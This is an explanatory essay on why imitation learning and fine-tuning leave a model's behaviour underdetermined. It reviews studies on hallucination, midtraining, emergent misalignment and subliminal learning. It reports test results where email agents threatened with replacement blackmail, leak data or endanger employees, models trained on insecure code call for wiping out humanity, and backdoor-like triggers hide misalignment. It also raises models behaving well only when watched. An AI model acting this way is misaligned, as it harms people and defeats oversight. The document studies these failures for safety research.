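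Using this rule requires knowing what causes what. If a host put the prize behind whichever door the player picked, choosing left would be evidence that the prize is on the left. Recordings of the two games would look the same, so the learner can't tell from them alone which rule applies.

Ortega and colleagues also describe how to train a model to behave this way without writing out the causes. The model acts, and a demonstrator who knows the hidden fact says what they would have done at each step. The model's own action stays in its history, while the loss applies to the demonstrator's answer. This resembles DAgger but is needed for a different reason. Enough recordings and a large enough network can make DAgger unnecessary when the learner sees everything the demonstrator sees, but they don't remove the error when the demonstrator knows more.

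Recordings are not enough because they cannot continue from the learner's choice. If the learner goes left in a game where the recorded demonstrator went right, the rest of the recording no longer applies. A different recording that begins with "left" doesn't help either, because it comes from a game where the prize was on the left. Ortega and colleagues did not solve the problem of learning only from recordings. They expect the error to be small when the learner soon discovers the hidden fact from its observations, for example by seeing a sign that shows where the prize is.

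An imitator with correct beliefs can still fail to seek information it lacks. If the left door had a peephole, a sensible player who didn't know where the prize was would look through it. The demonstrator already knows and never needs to look, so an imitator won't learn to look either, even if the demonstrator corrects it at every step.

For a chatbot, the user's words are observations and its own words are actions. Suppose radiologists dictate reports while looking at X-rays, and a model trains on the text alone. The model may guess that the fracture is in the left wrist, then recommend a cast for the left wrist as if it had seen the image. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues count this among the structural reasons predictive models can fail as assistants in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*. The doctors' edits that Jeong and colleagues studied carry a similar risk, because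 many added facts that weren't in the model's input.

### Robots that learn from better-informed experts

Robotics engineers sometimes give the demonstrator extra information on purpose. In a simulator, they train an expert on the robot's exact position and speed, which is easier than training it on camera images. They then train a second policy, which has only the images, to copy the expert. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) studied when this works better than training the second policy directly by reinforcement learning.

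Their theoretical model assumes that each observation is unreliable with a small probability δ and otherwise reveals the true state. If the state changes predictably, the learner can combine observations, so one bad image matters little after several good ones. If the learner has access to its full history, its total loss from not seeing the state stays at around δ or less, however long the task is. If the state also changes at random, old observations lose their value. Song and colleagues construct tasks in which the chance that the learner's run departs from the expert's grows roughly as δH, where H is the number of steps, until a departure is close to certain. Remembering more observations doesn't help in those tasks.

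The experiments used a simulated walker, dog and humanoid, with policies that usually received the last three observations. When the robots' movements were predictable, copying the expert with DAgger gave the best results and took less computing time than reinforcement learning. Behaviour cloning was competitive only on the easier tasks. When Song and colleagues added random noise to the motors, reinforcement learning did better at the higher noise levels. Reinforcement learning can find what works with the observations available to the robot, whereas an imitating policy is trained to match decisions that depend on information it doesn't have.

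Song and colleagues also tested how task length, from 50 to 450 steps, affected the imitators' performance. They scaled the rewards so that longer runs could not earn more, and adjusted for how accurately each imitator predicted the expert's actions. Behaviour cloning's shortfall grew strongly with task length, while DAgger's grew less. Foster and colleagues had found almost no such growth in similar tasks, but their imitators could represent the demonstrator exactly. Song and colleagues therefore suggest that errors grow with task length mainly because no policy available to the learner matches the demonstrator, a problem called misspecification, rather than because there are too few demonstrations. However, the two sets of experiments also differed in other ways, so a test that changed only what the expert could see would be more convincing.

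Choosing a different expert can reduce the mismatch. An expert is hard to copy if it acts very differently in states that look alike to the learner. Song and colleagues trained experts with various amounts of motor noise, then had learners copy them in an environment with a fixed amount. Some experts trained with more noise than this produced better learners than the expert trained with exactly this amount. The improvement was large for the humanoid and small for the dog. This may be because noise forces an expert to leave a margin for error, so its choices depend less on details the learner can't see.

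### Teaching a model facts it doesn't have

A person who writes an example answer for a chatbot also has knowledge of the subject that is hidden from the model. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a lecture at Berkeley in April 2023 that training on such answers can teach a model to make things up. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Schulman described a pretrained model as containing something like a network of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it how to use them.

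Suppose a training example pairs a question about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo with the answer "Solo". If the model already has that fact, the example trains it to answer questions from facts it has learned. If it doesn't, the example trains it to produce a confident answer with no basis for one. The answer is correct in both cases, and the person who wrote it usually can't tell which case applies.

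In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) adds that the model might just memorise the new fact, which would do no harm. The danger is that it learns something more general, as fine-tuning is meant to make it do. Goldberg limits the argument to questions the model must answer from its own knowledge, because in a summarisation task the text supplies the facts.

That limit helps to answer one objection. Some readers pointed out that in OpenAI's own InstructGPT results, the fine-tuned model made things up less often than both the original GPT-3 and the version trained further by reinforcement learning. But those figures came from tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text supplied, so they don't test Schulman's claim.

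Fine-tuning can add the missing facts to a model, but it can also introduce errors. In an experiment published in 2024, Zorik Gekhman and others varied how many of the fine-tuning examples contained facts new to the model. The model learned these examples more slowly than the rest, and the more of them it learned, the more wrong answers it gave to other questions.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced this with newer models and looked for the cause. They asked each question 20 times, with different sample questions in the prompt. A fact counted as known if the model was consistently right and as unknown if it was never right. They then fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on other facts it already knew. Its accuracy rose to 93% while it was learning the question format,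 then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy ended at 96%.

Schulman's argument offers one explanation, that the model was picking up a habit of answering without knowing. Kaplan and colleagues compared this with two others: that the model was running out of room for facts, and that new facts were disturbing similar old ones. They taught the model that invented places were in real countries. Some places had names like "Bergadena", built from pieces of real names, and others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both kinds should encourage guessing equally and take up similar room. With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points for the realistic names and by at most 4 for the codes. With 10,000 facts, names that were partly code fell in between:

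| Type of name | Fall in accuracy on real places |
|---|---|
| Random code | 2.1 points |
| Mostly code | 3.8 points |
| Partly code | 7.2 points |
| Realistic name | 10.3 points |

This is good evidence that similar facts interfere with each other, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece makes the model more likely to put Milan there too. It is weaker evidence against Schulman's argument, because a habit of guessing might also spread more easily between questions that look alike. More importantly, the test covered only facts the model had known before, whereas Schulman's argument is about questions the model could never answer.

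Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied that situation more directly and found that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the answers given in the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. Changing those answers to "I don't know" changed how the model responded to unfamiliar questions. Lin, Gao and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning on human-written answers can make a model less factual when the answers contain knowledge that is new to it. So fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts seems able to do harm in two separate ways, by damaging what a model already knew and by shaping how it answers when it knows nothing.

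Kaplan and colleagues found two ways to limit the damage to the model's existing knowledge. When they updated only the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, the model learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, and its accuracy on the old ones stayed at 93%. When they penalised the model for moving away from the probabilities assigned by an earlier copy of itself, it learned nearly all the new facts, and its accuracy on the old ones fell by only about 2 points from its peak instead of 15. Both methods also helped when the researchers fine-tuned the model on 15,000 ordinary instruction-following examples. But neither result shows whether the model had become less likely to guess about things it had never known.

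### Documents or conversations

The form of the training text may also matter. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe teaching Anthropic's Claude models about their constitution, a document that sets out the character and values the company wants them to have. They produced several sets of documents about it in the style of ordinary pretraining text. They then turned each set into conversations in which a user asks a question and the assistant replies with a lightly reworded version of the document. They trained separate models on the two formats.

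The models trained on documents did better on every test of how well they recalled facts and how often they made things up. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions, which depend more on behaviour than on knowledge. Kutasov and colleagues give an explanation close to Schulman's. A model learns most of its facts from documents during pretraining. Conversations mostly teach it how the assistant behaves, so a conversation full of unfamiliar facts may teach it that the assistant invents things when that topic comes up.

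The comparison supports using documents for new knowledge, but it doesn't test the explanation. The documents may have worked better because they were more like the text the model had already been trained on. The facts were also all about Claude. If Kaplan and colleagues are right about interference, documents about Bergadena might interfere with a model's existing knowledge of Milan just as much as conversations would, and nobody in these studies tested this.

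### Teaching a model to admit ignorance

An obvious reply to Schulman is to include examples in which the assistant says that it doesn't know. Schulman recommended this too, but warned that such examples show a model how to express uncertainty without showing it when to do so. Whether an example is helpful depends on what the particular model knows:

| | Example gives the right answer | Example says "I don't know" |
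|---|---|---|
| The model knows the fact | Teaches it to use its knowledge | Teaches it to withhold knowledge |
| The model doesn't know it | Teaches it to guess | Teaches it to admit ignorance |

The same dataset can therefore suit one model but not another. Goldberg points out that this affects developers who fine-tune a model on a stronger model's answers. The student learns to answer confidently when only the teacher has the fact, and may learn to decline when only the student has it. Attaching refusals to certain subjects isn't enough either, because if all the examples of "I don't know" concern obscure people, the model may learn to decline questions about people, including ones it could answer.

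Developers can avoid much of this by testing the model before writing the examples. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) lists fine-tuning on answers chosen to suit the model's ability among the current approaches to false statements. Reflection chose refusals for Beam this way.

Even a careful test measures only what the model knew before fine-tuning. In Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment, the model lost about 15 points of accuracy on facts it had known at the start. Examples that told it to answer questions about the lost facts would have matched what it knew when the developers wrote them, but not by the end of training. Developers who add many new facts may therefore need to test the model again and rewrite the examples.

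## What a set of examples leaves undecided

Even if a demonstrator makes no mistakes and knows nothing that the learner doesn't, the examples can leave open what the learner will do in other situations. One set of examples fits many ways of behaving elsewhere, which researchers call underspecification. The argument that underspecification limits imitation has three steps.

1. Any finite set of examples fits many policies.
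2. Training produces one of them. Which one depends on the learner's design, its random starting weights and its pretraining, as well as on the examples.
3. Good behaviour on the examples therefore doesn't settle how the learner will behave elsewhere.

The first step is arithmetic. Suppose the examples leave out 20 situations, each with two possible actions. A policy can match every example and still make those 20 choices in any combination, so 2^20 policies, or about a million, have exactly the same log loss on the examples. Most are odd mixtures that no network would learn in practice, so the argument depends mainly on the second step, and on whether the learner's own tendencies lead it to a good policy.

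Underspecification is a separate problem from compounding error, which starts with a copying mistake and grows over many steps. The H²ε bound on compounding error is zero for a learner that copies perfectly, but underspecification remains even then, and even when the task has a single step. A model that reproduces all its examples may still give a harmful one-word answer to a new kind of question. Foster and colleagues' guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it covers only tasks of the kind the demonstrator recorded. DAgger-style corrections help only if the learner gets into the undecided situations while someone is there to correct it.

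For example, the rules "brake when the car's own brake light is on" and "brake for pedestrians" fitted the recordings almost equally well, and the driving network learned the first, which was wrong.

### How much depends on the learner

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, measured how much chance in pretraining can matter. They pretrained 278 copies of a small transformer on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The copies differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. They then fine-tuned each copy on a new task, giving the angle between two lines that each joined a pair of cities. The four cities in each fine-tuning example were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The test questions mixed cities from both groups.

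On new questions of the familiar kind, the median copy got 89% right. On the mixed questions, the copies' best scores ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 of the 278 reached 30%. Their final pretraining losses were all within 5% of each other and were little help in predicting which copies would score well.

Before fine-tuning two poor copies, Yang and Park also tried to give them a good copy's ability. Training them to match the good copy's internal representations raised their scores on mixed questions to 28% and 27%. Training them to match its outputs instead left their scores at about 7%, although their predictions had moved closer to the good copy's. Two models can therefore behave very similarly and still learn different things from the same examples. These were tiny models on an artificial task, but transferring representations also worked in two small language models, Pythia-160M and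 Pythia-410M.

The same fine-tuning can have different effects on two versions of a model from one pretraining run. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the same fine-tuning to two versions of an OLMo 3 model, saved after 4.5 trillion and 4.9 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning on maths, the earlier version scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and the later one 29.8%. Another test measured resistance to attacks in which the attacker writes the opening of a harmful answer for the model to continue. After general fine-tuning with 1,000 safety examples, the earlier version scored 53% and the later one 21%. The researchers had picked these two versions because they differed consistently on a set of simpler tests, so a random pair would probably differ less.

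### Two values from the same cheese preferences

Developers can influence what a model learns before it is fine-tuned on examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a midtraining stage, between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss how it should behave and why.

In Li and colleagues' simplest experiment, the fine-tuning examples showed an assistant preferring cream cheese to Brie and making similar choices about other cheeses. Such an assistant might value affordability, favour American things or simply like certain cheeses. The researchers wrote one set of documents that attributed the preferences to affordability and another that attributed them to pro-American values. They trained a Llama 3.1-8B model on each set, then fine-tuned both models on the same cheese examples.

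The first model later preferred cheaper items in areas the examples had not covered, such as art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copying the cheese examples more accurately would not have made the two models behave alike, because the examples fit both values.

This shows that identical examples can leave models with different values. It doesn't yet show that the documents changed what the models learned from the cheese examples, since documents about American values might make a model pro-American without any cheese. Li and colleagues found that the documents alone had a weaker effect than documents and examples together. But the examples may have had an effect of their own, which the comparison has to subtract. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, did this by approximately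 repeating the experiment on six models and calculating

T(documents, cheese) − T(no documents, cheese) − T(documents, no cheese) + T(no documents, no cheese)

where T is how strongly the model's answers express the value. The result is zero if the documents have the same effect with and without the cheese examples. It is positive if the two strengthen each other.

| Model | Affordability | Pro-America |
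|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | +0.160 |
| Gemma | +0.115 | +0.043 |
| OLMo | −0.008 | +0.092 |
| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Nemo | +0.199 | +0.010 |
| Granite | +0.084 | +0.062 |

Six of the 12 results were clearly positive, one was borderline and five were indistinguishable from zero. In three models, the version trained on pro-America documents was more pro-American without the cheese examples than with them. The cheese experiment is therefore good evidence that examples don't settle which value a model learns from them, but documents don't reliably control which value it learns.

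### An email agent that may be replaced

Li and colleagues also tested the method on more serious behaviour. In a test of agentic misalignment, a model works as a company's email agent and discovers that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this by leaking confidential data or endangering an employee. The documents for this experiment explained how fear of being shut down can undermine good judgment, and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. In each fine-tuning example, the assistant followed the same principles while answering a single message.

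| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor examples | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Documents followed by examples without written-out reasoning also did better than examples with reasoning on their own. When Baines and colleagues retested the released models, they got similar figures, including 3% and 11% for the combination.

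More examples could have much of the same effect as the documents. Li and colleagues varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. Adding the documents helped at every size, and with them Qwen2.5 needed only about a fortieth as many examples for a comparable result. On Qwen3, however, training on examples with reasoning brought misconduct close to zero at the largest sizes even without the documents, so the test was too easy to show whether the documents still helped. Each condition in this comparison had only one training run.

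Li and colleagues started with documents that gave only five rules. They then made two longer versions of about equal length, one explaining the values behind the rules and the other splitting them into more detailed rules. Both versions led to less misconduct than the bare rules. In one kind of failure, a model reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the explanations.

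### A few examples that disagree

Documents have less influence when the examples contradict them. Baines and colleagues studied this in a fictional world of sea trade, where a model assigns crews to trading runs. The model can either follow a charter, whose rules for sharing out work never mention cost, or choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents favouring one motive or the other. They then fine-tuned each copy on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

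In new cases where the motives conflicted, the copy trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the copy trained on profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour the opposite motive. After this change, the first copy followed the charter in 13% of cases, and the second chose the cheapest crew in 46%.

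Baines and colleagues conclude that the effects of midtraining are brittle. But the 164 examples in which the demonstrator picks the cheapest crew against the charter were the only ones that distinguished between the two motives. Suppose one policy gives the charter's choice a probability of 0.99, and another gives the same probability to the cheapest crew. Their losses are equal on the 8,028 ambiguous examples, where both policies favour the same crew. On each of the 164 others, the charter policy has a loss of 4.6 and the cheapest-crew policy a loss of 0.01. The difference adds up to about 754, and adding more ambiguous examples would not reduce it.

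A few examples can thus settle a question that thousands of others leave open, and can settle it wrongly if they are careless and all err in the same direction. Chatting with the model would not have revealed the change in this case, because after the fine-tuning with 2% conflicting examples, the copy trained on charter documents still knew the charter and endorsed it in chat about as often as before.

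Documents were also a weak substitute for examples of particular rules. In one experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 53% of the time if it had trained on charter documents and 19% if it had not. For a smaller Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. In another experiment, the models learned an invented programming language from documents, then trained on programs that used only four of its eight special rules. This made them use the other four less, with GLM-4.5-Air's rate falling from about 75% to 50%.

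OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports a largely negative result. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of documents in which fictional AIs behaved well, and another copy on documents in which the AIs behaved badly. After further training on maths, coding and other reasoning tasks, the two copies still differed on questions similar to the documents. On tests of how they acted as agents, neither differed significantly from a copy that had seen no such documents. The later training included no safety examples, so the experiment doesn't test the combination that worked for Li and colleagues, but it does suggest that the effect of such documents can fade when other training follows.

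### Examples with and without reasons

Anthropic used the same kind of test on its Claude models, with scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaged research and framing someone for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues began with training examples as close to the test as they could make them. They generated scenarios in which an AI could advance a strong goal unethically, such as by sabotaging a competing system. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant didn't act unethically and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The misconduct rate fell only from 22% to 15%.

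The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to respect established rules and be open about uncertainty. They removed these instructions before training. The assistant still resisted the temptation, but it was more likely to discuss the ethics of its decision. With the best set of instructions, misconduct fell to about 3%. Nearly tripling the data reduced it to about 1%.

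A transcript that shows only what an assistant did doesn't settle why the assistant did it. An assistant that declines to blackmail someone may think blackmail is wrong, may expect it to fail, or may have been busy with another task. If the transcript also includes the assistant's explanation, the model has to predict that text too, and a policy that would decline for a different reason predicts it badly and has a higher loss.

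The most efficient examples looked much less like the test. In these, a user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave advice. One user, who protected a power grid from cyberattacks, asked how far automated defences should act without human approval. Three million tokens of such advice reduced misconduct as much as about 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test.

To write the advice, Claude had drafted and revised the user's question, drafted an answer, and then rewritten the answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers skipped revising the questions, misconduct after training was 2%. When they skipped rewriting the answers, it was 19%, not much better than the initial 22%. The rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons. A cleaner experiment would keep the advice the same and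 remove only the explanation.

Kutasov and colleagues also ran automated audits covering a much wider range of situations. Training on scenarios like the test improved the test results without reducing misconduct in the audits, which made the test a poorer guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere. The model trained on advice did best on the audits' overall measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training had included the test-like scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

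The proposed explanation for the original misconduct is that the examples left a gap, which the model filled from pretraining. Nearly all of the earlier safety training consisted of chats in which the assistant had no tools. When the model had access to email in a dramatic scenario, it may have fallen back on how AIs behave in science fiction. Two findings support this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, and training on new stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misconduct even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

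### Good behaviour far from the examples

The model that reached 3% also learned by imitation, through the same supervised fine-tuning, but from demonstrations that included their reasons. The drop from 22% to only 15% therefore shows the failure of one kind of example, not of imitation in general. Including reasons is not a complete remedy, though, because a model can learn to state a principle without acting on it, as the copy of GLM-4.5-Air did when it endorsed the charter while choosing the cheapest crew.

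Google DeepMind reported further evidence in favour of examples in June 2026. Its researchers wrote a short list of positive traits, and Gemini 3.1 Pro generated conversations in which an assistant showed them. They fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on these conversations, each of which contained one question and one answer, mostly on difficult personal or ethical problems. The researchers then tested it in four settings that differed from the examples:

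- The model played a therapist whose client tried to get it to confirm delusions.
- It worked on tasks where breaking a constraint would improve its performance.
- It acted as the email agent in a version of the agentic misalignment test.
- It talked for five turns with another model that kept changing tactics to make it violate one of the traits.

The examples improved behaviour in all four, though only mildly in some. Midtraining on documents helped in most of them, but the team spent many weeks on it without positive results and often damaged the model's other abilities.

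The same project also produced a small, clear case of underspecification. The team wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was vague, so it wrote examples of the model doing this. Each example was reasonable, but the model began to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". Examples that contain only vague requests fit both "ask when the request is vague" and "always ask". The team found that mixing in ordinary chat data helped a lot with gaps in what its examples covered. Ordinary conversations contain many clear requests, to which the two policies would respond differently.

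Pretraining often fills such gaps well. InstructGPT could follow instructions in languages that barely appeared in its examples. Claude Sonnet 4 avoided misconduct in 78% of test runs before the new training, although its safety examples had hardly covered tool use. Developers have little reason to notice a gap when the model does what they would have wanted.

How a model fills a gap may also be predictable. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on examples of unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject, then tested them on others. For a given pair of subjects, the rate of such answers in one usually predicted the rate in the other, and much the same curve fitted all five models. A curve fitted to four of the models typically explained 67% of the variation in the fifth for unsafe answers and 94% for sycophancy. Changing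 the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the curve. But with the same examples, unsafe behaviour spread less when the researchers updated only the last three layers instead of only the first three.

### Which version of the argument survives

Examples can produce good behaviour in situations they don't cover, as the results from Anthropic and Google DeepMind show. Finitely many examples never force a learner to adopt one particular policy, but this is true of anything that learns from limited evidence, including people, and it doesn't show that the resulting policy is bad.

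Developers can't tell from a good score on the examples, or on new examples of the same kind, which of the policies that fit the examples the model has learned. They can sometimes find out by testing the model in situations where those policies would lead to different actions, and then add examples from those situations. This was easy in the sea-trade experiment because the researchers had designed both motives and could calculate which choice each would lead to.

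Telling two policies apart is much harder when nobody has thought of the alternative, or when a test can't reproduce the situation that matters. Suppose one assistant behaves well because it is honest, and another because it expects someone to check. They would act differently only when they believed nobody was checking, and a model that recognises a test won't believe that. OpenAI raises a related doubt that training on documents might reduce misconduct in tests by making models better at recognising tests.

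## Traits the examples were not meant to teach

Gaps in the examples leave some behaviour undecided, but fine-tuning can also change behaviour that earlier training had settled, on subjects the examples never mention. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds. The model could then answer unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, for instance by saying that the United States had 38 states.

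### Insecure code and harmful answers

The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and others reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026).

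Most of the model's answers were still harmless. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of harmful answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley and others had picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance, which is the fairer estimate.

Betley and others also trained models on two control datasets. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code, and models trained on it did not give the harmful answers. In the other, the assistant gave the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on secure programming. Models trained on this dataset gave almost no harmful answers to the standard questions.

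The second control rules out the insecure code alone as the cause, because the models learned to write the same code in both cases. The difference was whether the user had asked for insecure code. Betley and others suggested that hiding a security hole from a user is hard to explain without malicious intent, whereas giving a teacher the requested example is ordinary helpfulness. On this view, training teaches the model something about the kind of assistant that would give such answers.

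In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later reworded the standard questions to resemble the class requests, including a note that the answer was for legitimate purposes only. GPT-4.1 models trained on the class version now gave harmful answers 7.1% of the time, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. For GPT-4o the figure was only 0.3%. In GPT-4.1, then, some harmful behaviour remained despite the innocent explanation, but it was partly confined to prompts that resembled the training examples.

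The effect also varies between models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they trained on insecure code showed it in both training runs. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters. Smaller models can show the effect when trained on other data. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that wrong advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance affected GPT-4o more than insecure code did.

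### Inferring a character from its answers

Anthropic's persona selection model turns the idea of inferred intent into a general account of fine-tuning. During pretraining, a language model learns to imitate many characters, including real people, fictional villains and AI systems. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each example gives more weight to characters who would have answered that way:

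new weight of a character ∝ old weight × P(answer | prompt, character)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model initially treats an honest assistant as 1,000 times as likely as a malicious one. An honest assistant leaves an unmentioned security hole in 5% of its code, and a malicious one in 50%, so each insecure example multiplies the odds of malice by ten. After three examples the two are equally likely, and after six the malicious assistant is 1,000 times as likely as the honest one. If the user has asked for flawed code, both assistants would supply it about equally often, so the examples barely change the odds.

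Taken literally, this calculation predicts near certainty long before the 6,000th example, which is hard to reconcile with harmful answers to only 6% of questions. *The persona selection model* allows for more than one character, though. Training may also favour a sarcastic or careless assistant, and the prompt can affect which character appears. The account therefore predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

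Wang and colleagues found evidence for it inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts, to find features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then strengthened or weakened each one. Strengthening a feature they call the "toxic persona" made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. In pretraining text, this feature responds to quotes from morally questionable characters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) also controlled the effect through single features in four open models, reaching harmful-answer rates of up to 62%.

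These interventions show that such features can cause harmful answers, but not that the model has switched to a new character everywhere. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that it hasn't. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close the model's internal representation of each test prompt was to the average representation of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts further from that average drew less harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20, so the answer to any one prompt is harder to predict than this figure suggests.

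The same bad content produced about half as much misalignment, on average, when it appeared as code instead of advice. This is easier to explain if the change in behaviour is strongest on prompts that the model already represents as similar to the examples. It is difficult to explain if the model learns only that the assistant is malicious, since malice is equally evident in both formats.

### Remedies that can hide the problem

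Fine-tuning on harmless examples can suppress emergent misalignment, but some may remain. Wang and colleagues suppressed it completely on their test by fine-tuning the affected model on about 200 harmless examples. Dubiński and colleagues added an instruction to the standard questions to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code data. Even after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples of good chat behaviour, GPT-4o still gave harmful answers to 0.41% of these prompts, compared with none before any of the fine-tuning.

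Mixing good and bad examples from the start hid far more of the harmful behaviour. In one test, 20% of the examples contained insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, GPT-4o gave harmful answers less than 0.4% of the time. With the instruction about Python strings, the rate was 22.3%. GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers less than 2.1% of the time on the standard questions and 31.2% of the time with the instruction.

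The trigger can be a topic as well as a format. In another dataset, recipes contained poison only if they also contained fish, and the poisoned recipes made up a fifth of the total. GPT-4o fine-tuned on this dataset gave no harmful answers to a user bored on a road trip, but gave harmful answers 8.7% of the time when the trip was for fishing. Training favoured this distinction because a model that is harmful only when fish are involved fits both the poisoned and the safe recipes.

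Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early. In five of the seven training runs where open models became misaligned, they found an earlier version that had learned at least 90% of the coding task without a detectable change in its other behaviour. But one model they had stopped early behaved much like its fully trained version when given adversarial prompts, so testing with ordinary questions had again failed to detect behaviour that cues could bring out.

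### A preference hidden in numbers

In emergent misalignment, someone who reads the data can at least see that the code is insecure. Subliminal learning can pass on a trait through data with no visible connection to it. Alex Cloud and others reported it in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A teacher model receives an instruction to love a certain animal, such as cats.
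2. It continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A student model trains on about 10,000 of the remaining answers, without seeing the instruction about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the teacher's favourite. In experiments by Cloud and others, the preference passed from teacher to student when both started from the same model, but not when they started from different ones.

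A toy model with two adjustable weights, a and b, shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the model's preference for cats is b, its tendency to write certain numbers is a + b, and both weights start at zero. In one copy, the teacher, b is raised to 1, which also raises its number tendency to 1. A second copy, the student, starts at zero and is trained only on the teacher's numbers. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes both of the student's weights equally because both affect the numbers equally. The student matches the teacher's number tendency at a = b = 0.5, which also gives it half of the teacher's preference for cats.

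Suppose instead that the student comes from a different pretraining run and its number tendency is a − b. Training it to match the teacher's numbers moves it to a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, which weakens its preference for cats.

The same reasoning covers large networks if the teacher has changed only a little. Let d be the difference between the teacher's weights and the shared starting weights, and let J describe how much each output on the training text responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs have then shifted by about Jd. A small training step that reduces the squared difference in outputs moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this direction and d is

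dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|²

which is never negative. Whatever the text is about, imitating the teacher's outputs therefore moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them. If the two models start from different weights, J differs between them and the overlap can have either sign.

That argument gives a condition under which transfer should happen. It doesn't prove that transfer is impossible otherwise, and Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that it isn't. They trained many small students on numbers and compared them with control students whose teachers had no special preference. The table shows how often a student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median gain in those cases:

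| Teacher and student | Pythia models | OLMo models |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% of runs, gain of 35.3 points | 86% of runs, gain of 9.6 points |
| Different starting weights and pretraining data or data order | 19% of runs, gain of 0.8 points | 37% of runs, gain of 2.5 points |

So a shared starting point makes a large difference with number data, but it isn't necessary. Transfer between unrelated models is unreliable. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between an OLMo and a Qwen model, in either direction, for three animals.

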